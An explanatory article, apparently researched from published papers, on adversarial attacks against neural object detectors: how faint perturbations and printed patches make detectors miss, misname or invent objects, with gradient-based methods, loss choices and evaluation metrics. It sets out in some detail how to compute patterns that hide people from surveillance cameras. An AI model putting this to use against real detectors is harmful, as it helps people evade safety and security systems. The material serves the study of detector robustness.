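# Adversarial patterns against object detectors: why machines misread what people see as ordinary

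## What does an object detector do, and what counts as fooling it?

An object detector is a program that finds and names the things in an image. Given a street photograph, it outputs a list of boxes, each with a class name ("person", "car", "stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driverless cars, security cameras and robots rely on detectors to locate people and obstacles. Current detectors are neural networks. Engineers train them by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until their boxes match those that people have drawn on a large set of images, rather than by writing rules for what a person looks like.

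An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake a person would not. For an object detector, the alteration might be a square printed on a shirt. Anyone looking at the photograph sees a man in a brightly patterned shirt, but the detector draws no box around him.

The research began with image classifiers, simpler models that give a whole picture one label. Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, in *DetectorDetective*, credit Szegedy and colleagues (2013) with showing that structured noise too faint to see could make a classifier give wrong answers. In 2017, Brown and colleagues computed a visible, printable patch designed to keep working when turned, moved or resized. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, call it the first successful design of its kind. Researchers then turned to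 detectors. Stop signs were an early target, and in 2019 Thys and colleagues computed a patch that hid pedestrians from a detector.

### From pixels to boxes

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. The first part of the network, the backbone, turns that grid into a coarser one, in which each cell holds a long list of numbers called features. Features respond to things like edges, textures and parts of objects. Each cell depends on a wide area of the image, 171 or 228 pixels across in the two networks used in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). A sticker can therefore change the features for parts of the scene that it does not touch.

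The network uses the features to compute candidate boxes, usually far more than there are objects, and scores each one. In many detectors, this confidence score is the product of an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and a class score, which estimates whether that object is, for example, a person. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two clean-up steps that follow. First, the program discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. It then removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next-highest box that remains.

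Detectors differ mainly in how they find candidate boxes. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. In the first, a small network slides over the feature grid and places nine reference boxes (three sizes in three shapes) at every position, or about 20,000 boxes for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. It scores each box only on how likely it is to contain an object of any kind, and removing duplicates leaves about 2,000. The second stage classifies and adjusts the best of these, often only 300.

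YOLO, short for "you only look once", is a one-stage detector, so it skips the proposals. The original version, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), lays a seven-by-seven grid over the image and predicts two boxes per cell. It predicts all 98 boxes in a single pass, which makes it fast enough to process 45 images a second.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of its input to every other part. DETR has a fixed number of output slots, and each slot outputs either a box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, so the model learns to produce one box per object and doesn't need a separate step to remove duplicates. Most detectors built on convolutional networks, the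 older design, still need that step, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), though YOLO26 itself does not.

### Three boxes on one person

Suppose three candidate boxes lie on one person, with scores of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.44, and the threshold is 0.5. The detector discards the 0.44 box because it scores below the threshold. The other two overlap heavily, so duplicate removal keeps the 0.92 box and deletes the 0.81 box. The output is one box on one person, which is correct.

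Suppose an attacker finds a pattern that lowers the 0.92 box's score to 0.30 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The threshold removes that box, but the 0.81 box now survives because no higher-scoring box suppresses it. The detector still reports the person, with a slightly lower score. To hide the person, the pattern has to push every box on the person below 0.5 without raising the 0.44 box above that threshold. If the threshold were 0.3, the pattern would have to lower the 0.44 box too.

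Real detectors make this harder, because they can start from thousands of candidates. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) note in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* that an attack must fool all of them at once. But the attacker gets some help because the score is objectness multiplied by class score. For example, an objectness of 0.95 and a class score of 0.97 give a score of 0.92. If the attack cuts the objectness to 0.5 and leaves the class score unchanged, the score falls to 0.485, which is under the threshold.

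### Missed, misnamed and invented objects

A detector can miss an object that is there, give it the wrong name, or report an object that is absent. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, call the corresponding attacks vanishing, miscategorisation and fabrication. Attacks that make objects vanish also go by the name of hiding attacks, and those that invent objects by the name of appearing attacks. (Nguyen and colleagues list attacks on speed as well, which invent so many boxes that duplicate removal slows the whole system down.)

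Vellaichamy and colleagues show some of these errors in Faster R-CNN. When they altered a photograph of a kite, the detector drew boxes all over the empty sky and labeled some of them as cars. In another picture, it labeled a bear as a dog but kept the box in the same place. In a third, it still labeled a train correctly but put the box in the wrong place. Whether that counts as a miss depends on how far the box has moved.

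The score threshold can also turn a misnamed object into a missing one. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches*, a 2026 paper on attacks that use only a detector's output, reports a clear case of misnaming in which a digital patch changed a detector's label from boat, with a score of 0.91, to cat, with a score of 0.92. A physical patch in the same paper changed the label from bicycle, at 0.95, to motorbike, at 0.36. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would discard the motorbike box, leaving the bicycle undetected.

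### How to score an attack

Researchers judge a detector's box by comparing it with one that a person drew around the real object. They use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap, and a detector's box usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. A box can overlap much of the true box and still fail. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and one is shifted 50 pixels sideways from the other, half of each box overlaps the other, but their IoU is only 10,000 divided by 30,000, or 0.33. A box that covers only the top 45% of a person's true box has an IoU of 0.45 and also fails, even though the detector has found the person.

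Average precision (AP) measures a detector's output as a whole. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. To compute AP, the evaluator sorts all boxes of one class by confidence, works down the list, and records the precision at each level of recall. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes the version that the big competitions use, which averages the precision over equally spaced levels of recall. Scores go up to 100, and higher is better. Some benchmarks also average over stricter IoU thresholds. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the first real-time detector to pass 60 AP on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. That score is an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is lower than the detector's score at 0.5 alone would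 be.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. For a hiding attack, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* measures it as the proportion of objects detected in the clean image that have no box over them after the attack.

The two measures can rank the same attacks in opposite ways, because AP depends on how the boxes rank by score and hardly at all on the threshold. Evaluators often keep boxes with scores as low as 0.01. For example, a test set might have ten photographs with one person in each. Before any attack, the detector gives every person a score of 0.9 and no false box a score above 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. Pattern A lowers every person's score to 0.4. Pattern B lowers the people's scores only to 0.8, but the detector mistakes the pattern for a small extra person and gives it a score of 0.9.

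| | People reported | Success rate at hiding | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 10 of 10 | – | 100 |
| Pattern A | 0 of 10 | 100% | 100 |
| Pattern B | 10 of 10 | 0% | 50 |

Pattern A hides everyone, but AP doesn't change because the boxes around people still rank above every false box. Pattern B lowers AP without hiding anyone. It puts ten false boxes at the top of the list, so precision never exceeds ten correct boxes out of twenty. Yang and colleagues raised both problems for face detectors and concluded that AP is the wrong measure for such attacks.

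Success rates can also be misleading. Cao and colleagues show images in which a patch breaks one good box into several poor ones. AP drops to nearly zero, and a success rate that uses the 0.5 threshold counts the attack as successful, even though no person has gone completely undetected. A car that detected only the top half of a pedestrian would presumably still brake. They propose to count a person as hidden only if no reported box touches that person at all, but one hidden person is enough to make the whole image a success. *DETOUR* (2026), which studies tampering with detectors during training, counts a disappearance only when every object of the chosen class is gone. Hiding one of five pedestrians in a photograph would therefore be a success by the rule of Cao and colleagues and a failure by that of *DETOUR*.

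For patches that provoke false detections, *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographed patches, requires an IoU of only 0.10 because patches sometimes set off many small boxes. It also requires a confidence of 0.30, the default in a widely used collection of ready-made detectors. *ARMOR* (2026) avoids these cut-offs by reporting the average confidence on the real objects, and adds AP for its main results. A 90% success rate therefore means very little without the confidence threshold, the IoU threshold and whether the rate counts objects or images.

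### What the attacker changes and knows

Early attacks needed access to the digital file because they made tiny changes, called perturbations, to pixels across the whole image. An adversarial patch changes only one region but can change it by any amount, so someone can print it and carry it past a camera. An adversarial texture covers most of an object's surface, such as a whole outfit, so it stays in view when the wearer turns around.

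What the attacker knows about the detector matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects each score. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) computed hiding patches this way against 11 detectors in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. With no defence, AP for people averaged about 31, ranging from under 5 for a detector derived from DETR to 65 for YOLOv7.

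A black-box attacker does not have the detector's parameters. The attacker can query the detector repeatedly and adjust the pattern according to the scores it returns, but this uses a lot of resources and may raise an alarm. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the pattern on their own model and hope that it works on the target, which is called transfer. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the pattern with full knowledge of both the model and the defence. This is the most important test of any claim of protection.

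Studies disagree about which family of detectors is hardest to attack. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack. But the query attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches* suppressed 89.7% of its targets on the two-stage Faster R-CNN, compared with 77.5% on the one-stage YOLOv5 and 59.1% on a transformer detector. In the white-box tests of Zheng and colleagues, a transformer detector did worst. The attacks and measures differ, so these rankings probably depend as much on the attack as on the detector.

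### Errors with other causes

Object detectors make many mistakes even without an attack. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for diagnosing these errors, sorts them into six types: a wrong class, a badly placed box, both at once, a duplicate detection, a box on empty background, and a missed object. To judge an attack, researchers therefore have to compare the detector's errors on the same images with and without the pattern.

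Occlusion is easier to confuse with an attack, because anything stuck on a face covers part of it. Yang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing a computed patch with a square of random noise of the same size. On the easiest portion of their test images, a face detector found 73.4% of the faces with nothing added, 54.9% with noise over about a quarter of each face's box, and 2.7% with the computed patch. Covering the face therefore lowered the detection rate by about 18 percentage points, and the computed pattern lowered it by another 52.

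The threshold was a strict 0.99, so a face scored at 0.98 counted as missed. Unaltered photographs of other faces, pasted on in the same way, also cut the figure to between 30% and 40%, so even a picture that hasn't been optimised can disrupt detection considerably. Still, 2.7% is much lower than 30%. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) uses plain greyscale patches for the same kind of comparison.

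Tampering with training data is a different kind of attack. Drenkow and colleagues describe a detector that they trained with a hidden rule, or backdoor, that made it output "teddy bear" when a bull's-eye pattern appeared together with a person. Its output was correct when the bull's-eye was absent or appeared next to any other object. Planting a backdoor requires access to the training process, whereas an attacker can compute an adversarial pattern afterwards, against a model that its makers trained on clean data.

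## How can changes too faint to notice alter a detector's answer?

A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels consists of 519,168 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If someone raises one of those numbers slightly and runs the detector again, the score for "person" moves a little, up or down. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the number gives the score's sensitivity to that number. The gradient is the list of these sensitivities for all 519,168 numbers. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that number slightly would raise the score (positive) or lower it (negative).

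Measuring the list by trial would take more than half a million runs of the detector. But a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, so a program can calculate the list in one backward pass. It starts at the score, works out how strongly the score depends on the numbers in the last layer, then how strongly those depend on the layer before, and combines these sensitivities on the way back to the image. Engineers use this procedure, called backpropagation, to train networks.

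Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the detector's output is from the correct answer. Backpropagation calculates how sensitive the loss is to each parameter, and the training program then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Pixels enter the same arithmetic as parameters. If a network multiplies a weight w by a pixel value x, a small change in x changes the product by w times that amount. Backpropagation can therefore also calculate how sensitive the loss is to each pixel, with almost no extra computation. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, describe their attacks on detectors as training in reverse, because the attacks hold the weights fixed and update the image instead.

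### Half a million small changes

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. For example, such a model might give the 416 by 416 image a score of +2 for "person", which means a probability of 0.88. A score of 0 would mean a probability of 0.5. Each weight is either +0.001 or -0.001. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each one by 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

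Changing one value moves the score by about 0.000008. But the attacker can lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score down, and together they come to

519,168 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 4.07

The score falls from +2 to −2.07, and the probability from 0.88 to 0.11.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the image contains exactly as much noise as before, but about half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 720 here, and the score moves by only about 0.006. Random noise would have to be about 720 times stronger to do the same damage, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The damage therefore comes almost entirely from the alignment of the changes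 with the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general version. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a change of ε to each input, the score can move by ε × m × n. They tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They had to change each pixel by a quarter of the full range, which is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. Those images are tiny, so there are far fewer changes to add up. (Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed near-linear behaviour as the reason why deep networks fail, which is a separate and larger claim.)

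A real detector is not a linear model, but for small changes its gradient plays the part of the weights. The contrast with random noise holds there too. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, limited the change to 8/255 per value and attacked two transformer detectors. The AP of a standard DETR fell from 42.1 to 0.97 with a computed perturbation, but only to 39.9 with random noise under the same limit. For the stronger DINO-Swin-L, AP fell from 56.8 to 1.44 with the computed perturbation and to 56.2 with noise. (These figures average AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.)

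### The search under a size limit

An attacker with the model's parameters is looking for the perturbation that does the most harm without exceeding a set size. In symbols, with x for the image, δ for the perturbation, y for the correct answer and θ for the parameters, the problem is to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets out the problem this way for classifiers. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) does so for detectors and also requires the result to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

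The limit ε is an imperfect stand-in for "too faint to notice". Researchers can also limit the overall distance between the two images, or the number of pixels that differ, but a cap on each value is the simplest to work with, and 8/255 is a common choice. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) call their perturbations imperceptible, but they measured this with formulas rather than with viewers. On DETR, a standard index of similarity between the original and altered images was 0.87, where 1 means identical. So an attack within the limit may still leave visible grain, for example in a smooth sky.

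### One step, then many

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a very cheap way to attack this problem, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The attacker computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a two-class linear model, no other perturbation within the limit raises the loss more. For a deep network the method is an approximation, because the gradient changes as the image changes, and a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it partway through the step.

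The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The step α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any value that has drifted more than ε from the original back to that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues credit the multi-step idea to earlier work, but they argued for treating it as the standard test. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several small images. The resulting perturbations differed widely, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers, so an attacker does not need a lucky starting point. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that the search never reaches. They also ran it on small classifiers rather than detectors.

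Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, compared the two methods on the same DETR model, again averaging AP over the stricter thresholds. AP was 42.0 without an attack, 32.7 under the one-step method with ε at 0.03, and 9.5 under the iterative method. The iterative method had a slightly looser limit of 10/255, or about 0.04, but that does not explain the gap, because the one-step method still left an AP of 18.8 when ε was 0.1. The iterative method did produce more visible perturbations than some of the alternatives the paper tested.

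Both methods are old for this field, but researchers still use the iterative loop. Yahn et al. and Jayasundara et al. build on it, mainly by changing which quantity the loop increases or decreases.

### From one label to thousands of boxes

A classifier's loss compares one answer with one label. A detector's loss is a sum over all its candidate boxes, and it has three kinds of term:

L = sum over boxes of (confidence error + position error + class error)

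Chow and colleagues write out the loss for YOLOv3 as a sum of terms. The confidence term applies to every box and penalises low confidence where there is an object and high confidence where there is none. The position and class terms apply only to boxes that the training program has matched to a real object. Because the terms are added together, a single backward pass gives each pixel's combined effect on all the boxes. A pixel may help to hide one box and strengthen another, and its entry in the gradient is the net result.

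The sum also lets an attacker choose the kind of error. The attacker can write down a false answer and lower the loss against it, instead of raising the loss against the correct answer. To hide every object, Chow and colleagues set the false answer to an empty list. No box then has an object to match, so the position and class terms drop out and only a penalty on confidence remains. Lowering that penalty drives every box's confidence towards zero. To misname objects, they kept the detector's own boxes and replaced the labels. To invent objects, they raised the loss against the detector's own output.

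On 4,952 test photographs, with a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), the hiding attack cut YOLOv3's AP from 83.4 to 0.3. The inventing attack cut it to 1.4, and the two versions of the misnaming attack cut it to 4.6 and 1.7. The hiding attack was a little less effective against SSD512, another one-stage detector, cutting its AP from 79.8 to 9.9.

An attack does not need to use all three terms of the detector's loss (confidence, position and class). *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* compares four methods that use different parts of the loss, from confidence and position together to class alone. Lébé and colleagues write that an attack can also target the step that removes duplicate boxes.

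### Three hundred proposals or three thousand

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) carried out one of the first systematic attacks on detectors. They attacked the two-stage Faster R-CNN using only its class scores. For each proposed box on an object, they picked a wrong class at random. They then repeatedly changed the image to lower the score of the right class and raise that of the wrong one, each time summing over only the boxes that the detector still classified correctly.

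The proposals, normally about 300, depend on the image. If the attacker fools those 300, the altered image may produce a somewhat different set, and the detector may classify the new boxes correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore removed fewer overlapping proposals while computing the perturbation, raising the allowed overlap from an IoU of 0.70 to 0.90. This left about 3,000 proposals per image, so dense that almost any new box would lie within a few pixels of one the attack had already covered. The attack became stronger as they included more proposals.

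They tested four versions of Faster R-CNN, with two backbones and two sizes of training set, on 4,952 photographs. As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which moved the numbers without changing them, and added it back to the image.

| Backbone and training set | AP, original images | AP, perturbed | AP, perturbation shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, smaller set | 58.7 | 3.6 | 58.3 |
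| ZFNet, larger set | 61.1 | 2.0 | 60.9 |
| VGG-16, smaller set | 69.1 | 5.9 | 68.7 |
| VGG-16, larger set | 72.1 | 3.4 | 72.0 |

The shuffled column shows that in a deep network, as in the linear example, changes of the same size do almost nothing once they no longer line up with the gradient. Extra training images raised accuracy on the original photographs, but both detectors trained on the larger set had a lower AP under attack.

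The perturbations had a root-mean-square size between 0.0015 and 0.0027 of the brightness range, which is less than one step out of 255. The search took 41 to 47 rounds on average for the two detectors with the smaller training set, and fewer than 1% of images were still unfinished at the cap of 150 rounds.

The perturbations' effect also depended heavily on the network. A perturbation that Xie and colleagues computed on the ZFNet detector with the smaller training set cut the AP of the other ZFNet detector from 61.1 to 22.2, but cut that of the VGG-16 detector with the smaller set only from 69.1 to 66.0. Summing perturbations from four networks worked better against an unfamiliar model, lowering the AP of the R-FCN detector from 80.2 to 64.5 on a small set of 110 images. Accuracy falls much further when the attack uses the target's own gradient.

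### Newer and larger detectors

Detectors are much more accurate than they were in 2017 but remain vulnerable to such attacks. Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve transformer detectors with a loss that adds up box and class errors over all objects, which cut AP by a factor of between 2.5 and 37.8. EVA, which has over a billion parameters, dropped from 62.1 to 12.2. DETA was the most resistant to this general attack, falling from 62.9 to 25.6, but a version designed only to hide objects cut its AP to 3.7. Larger models took longer to attack. Ten rounds took about 1.5 seconds per image on the smallest DETR and 54 seconds on EVA, which is still practical for anyone working on stored photographs.

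Jayasundara and colleagues designed an attack that does not use the detector's loss. In a transformer, attention weights set how much each part of the image draws on the others. The attack changes the pixels to disrupt these weights at the places where the detector had found objects. They tried spreading the weights evenly, reversing their order, shuffling them, and moving the peak to the least relevant place. Each method brought DETR's AP below 3. An attacker can therefore target any internal quantity the detector depends on, as long as backpropagation can connect it to the pixels.

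### Control of every pixel

All of these attacks need access to the digital image, and they change nearly all of it. On DETR, the perturbations of Yahn and colleagues altered about 97% of the pixels, including some in regions such as the sky above a boat. Most of the attacks also compute a new perturbation for each image. Chow and colleagues avoided this with a universal perturbation, which they computed once, over eight hours for one detector, and could then add to any image in about a thousandth of a second. It was weaker than the perturbations computed for each image, leaving YOLOv3 with an AP of 14.2 and SSD512 with 46.2, and it still covered the whole image.

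Someone who has broken into a camera's data feed might be able to alter the whole image slightly, but a person standing in front of the camera has no control over the road, the sky or the other people in the picture. Suppose their shirt fills 5% of the image in the linear example. Even if every value on the shirt changes by 2/255 in exactly the right direction, the score falls by only 0.2, from 2 to 1.8, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.86. To lower the score further, they would have to change the shirt's colours far more, and then anyone could see the pattern.

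## How does a visible pattern hide an object or invent one?

An adversarial patch gives up invisibility and gains contrast. Inside the patch, the attacker can set every pixel to any colour, instead of moving each value by two steps out of 255. In the linear example, the shirt that fills 5% of the image accounts for about 26,000 of the 519,168 numbers. If the fabric starts out mid-grey, each number can move by 0.5 in either direction. Moving all of them in the right direction lowers the score by

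25,958 × 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 13

The score falls from +2 to −11, and the probability of "person" falls from 0.88 to less than 1 in 50,000. Faint changes to the same shirt lowered the score by only 0.2. At full contrast, even a square covering less than 1% of the image could bring the score down to 0. High contrast has very little effect, though, unless the pattern also lines up with the weights. Setting each number to 0 or 1 by coin toss typically moves the score by only about 0.08.

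A visible patch can also be reused, whereas most of the faint perturbations described above are made for a single image. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues designed their patch to work in any scene, so someone can print it once without knowing what else the camera will record.

### One pattern for many photographs

A reusable pattern has to work on photographs that the attacker has never seen. The attacker therefore searches for the pattern P that does best on average:

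minimise the average of S( A(P, x, t) ) over photographs x and transformations t

Here t is a random change in the pattern's size, angle or brightness, and A is the step that pastes the changed pattern into the photograph. S is the detector's confidence that the object is there. The colours in P must stay within the range of a real image. The search follows the gradient, as before, but it changes only the pattern and combines the gradients from many photographs.

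Averaging over photographs prevents the pattern from depending on the details of one picture. A pattern that cancels the features of a man in a red coat is no use on a woman in a grey one. Averaging over transformations, which researchers call expectation over transformation, prevents the pattern from depending on one set of viewing conditions. For example, a pattern that works at only one of three angles might leave a person with scores of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.85, an average of 0.58. A pattern that gives 0.35 at every angle has a lower average, so the search selects it, and with a detection threshold of 0.5 it hides the person at all three angles. But a low average doesn't guarantee that the person is hidden at every angle. Scores of 0, 0 and 0.9 average only 0.3, yet the detector still finds the person at one angle.

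S also has to cover many boxes at once, and one way to do this is to set it to the highest score in the image. In the earlier example, three boxes on one person scored 0.92, 0.81 and 0.44. The search starts by lowering the 0.92 score. Once that score drops below 0.81, the second box has the highest score, so the next steps lower that one. The objective keeps improving until every box has a low score.

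Attackers often add further terms, for example to favour printable colours or to make the pattern resemble a familiar picture such as a dog. Each extra term narrows the choice of patterns, so it may weaken the attack.

### Lowering every box on a person

Stop signs all look alike, but people vary in clothing, size and pose, and have no fixed spot for a pattern. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a pattern for people to use against YOLOv2, a one-stage detector from 2016. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the current pattern at the centre of each person it found, and adjusted the pattern to lower the detector's scores.

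They tried lowering the objectness score, the class score, and the product of the two. As a control, they pasted squares of random noise in the same way.

| Patch | AP | People still detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| Random noise | 94.0 | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the class score | 82.1 | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower the product | 42.8 | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 25.5 | 26.5% |

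The top row is perfect by construction because the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs served as the correct answers. The figures therefore measure how much the patch changed the output, rather than how accurate the detector was. The last column uses a threshold of about 0.4.

Lowering the class score worked badly, even though the confidence depends on it as much as on objectness. Thys and colleagues found that it tends to switch the person to a different class instead of removing the box. One pattern they computed to lower the product of the class score and objectness came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a pattern is less likely to work on a detector whose training data contained no teddy bears. Lowering objectness alone avoids this problem.

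Most of the failures occurred when the patch was off the person's centre. The search had placed the patch only at the centre, so it didn't select for patterns that worked elsewhere.

Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, have no objectness score to attack. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* instead lowered YOLOv10's confidence in the class "person" in both of the network's output branches, and the patches still worked.

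### The same square without the computation

A patch on a person also covers part of that person, which could account for some missed detections. In the experiment by Thys and colleagues, a patch of random noise hid about 13 of every 100 people, and the best computed pattern hid about 74. If noise is a fair measure of occlusion, covering the body explains less than a fifth of the effect. Yang and colleagues found a similar result when they covered faces with noise.

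The gap is smaller in the YOLOv10 study. Plain grey squares, which covered about half of the people in the test photographs, lowered AP from 59 to 52. In the simplest of the study's four experiments, computed patterns lowered it by another 10 points on average and 16 at most. AP here is averaged over stricter IoU thresholds, and the 10-point figure includes versions of the detector that had already trained on patches. Occlusion therefore causes a substantial part of the loss, but the computed pattern usually adds more.

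A noise square is probably the stricter control because, like many computed patches, it has strong contrast and fine detail. A grey square shows only the effect of hiding what lies behind it. Without either control, readers can't tell how much of a study's result comes from the pattern.

### Features strong enough to outvote the object

These results show that the arrangement of the pixels matters, but not how it affects the network internally. At each position in its feature grid, the network has a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector's length, or norm, indicates how strongly the network responds there.

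Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, measured these lengths in image classifiers. They pasted a computed patch covering 5% of the image at random places in photographs. They divided the length of the change in the vectors at the patch by the average vector length in the unaltered photograph. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, this ratio was 1.05 in an early layer and rose to 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39 in the last layer.

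A few long vectors can decide the label because this kind of classifier averages the vectors from all positions before it chooses one. Suppose the final grid has 49 cells. In 33 of them, vectors of length 1 point towards "dog". In the 16 around the patch, vectors of length 3 point towards "toaster". The total for "toaster" is 48 and the total for "dog" is 33, so the classifier chooses "toaster" even though two-thirds of the cells still respond to the dog.

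Yu and colleagues also explained why the response at the patch has to be so strong. In theory, each deep feature depends on a very wide area of the image, but in practice most of the influence comes from the middle of that area and fades towards the edges like a bell curve. A small patch can therefore strongly affect only a few cells, and it has to change those enough to outweigh all the others. They estimated that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average vector length, and the estimate held for 99.2% of the images they tested. *PatchGuard* (2020) likewise reports extremely large values for the attacker's chosen class, and attributes their effect on the result to the simple averaging.

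Shortening the long vectors tests whether they cause the errors. When Yu and colleagues capped the lengths in ResNet-50, its accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 59.6%, even with new patches computed against the capped network. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. The unusually strong features therefore seem to cause most of the errors, but not all of them, because the new patches still lowered the capped network's accuracy by about 14 points.

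Each box a detector draws depends mainly on the features around it, not on an average over the whole image, so the arithmetic of the 49 cells doesn't carry over directly. A strong response could still outweigh weaker ones wherever a later layer adds them together, but there is less evidence for this in detectors. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) starts from the intuition that a small patch must cause large activations in the first layers, instead of building up its effect gradually. *SpaNN* (2025) also looks for patches in the first layer, in both detectors and classifiers. The measurements in ResNet-50 suggest that the change is no larger than an ordinary vector in the early layers and grows with depth. Both could be true, since an early change may be large enough to notice but still too small to alter the answer.

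### Drawing candidate boxes to the patch

A patch can also compete with real objects for the detector's boxes. Faster R-CNN passes only its few hundred highest-scoring candidate boxes to the second stage, so boxes around the patch could displace those around real objects if they score highly enough.

In *DPATCH* (2018), Liu, Yang and colleagues designed a small square patch to make a detector report it as the only object in a photograph. They placed the patch in the corner of the photograph and set a false target answer that listed only the patch. They then adjusted the patch to bring the detector's output closer to that answer. With "tv" as the false label, the average precision (AP) of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 75.1 to about 1. The size of the drop depended on the label. "Cow" also brought AP close to zero, but "bike" left it at about 25 and "boat" at 33.5.

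Liu and colleagues also trained a patch without targeting a particular class. They report that it lowered YOLO's AP from 65.7 to 0, although the per-class figures in the same table average about 3.4. When they counted candidate boxes by location, they found that the boxes were spread over the whole image without the patch but concentrated at the patch when it was present.

Two problems weaken this evidence that the patch hides everything else. First, false objects at the patch could have lowered AP on their own, as with Pattern B in the first section. Second, the patch's colours were impossible. Lee and Kolter (2019) point out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that the method never kept pixel values within the range of a real image.

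Lee and Kolter ran both methods on YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. With impossible colours and a fixed position, the DPatch method cut AP from 55.4 to 9.2. With valid colours and a patch that could appear anywhere, at varying sizes and angles, it cut AP from 55.4 to only 39.6. The second test is harder in several ways, so the colours may not explain the whole difference.

Lee and Kolter's own method worked much better in the harder test, cutting AP to 13.8. It raises the detector's error on the real objects, whereas DPatch rewards the detector for finding the patch. They suspect that the DPatch objective fails because the false answer lies in a single grid cell, so a detector that reports the patch incurs little penalty for reporting everything else too. The detector often did report both. In Lee and Kolter's objective, every cell that overlaps a real object counts, and the error grows most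 when the detector finds none of the objects.

They summarise the result as a fall in AP from 55.4 to single digits, but the two figures come from different confidence thresholds. The single-digit figure, 7.2, was measured at a threshold of 0.5, where the detector's AP without a patch was only 40.9. The drop is large either way. The patch could land anywhere, so it must sometimes have covered an object, but it also suppressed objects it did not touch. A printed copy also suppressed objects it did not touch in front of a webcam, though it had less effect on objects farther away and failed against the most confident detections.

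Lee and Kolter's plots of candidate boxes also show confidence concentrated at the patch. But that can't fully explain how a patch hides distant objects from YOLO, because each grid cell predicts its own boxes and duplicate removal deletes only boxes that overlap. A confident box in the corner therefore doesn't suppress a box on the other side of the picture. The patch must also be changing the features that the distant box depends on.

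### Hiding objects from the corner of the picture

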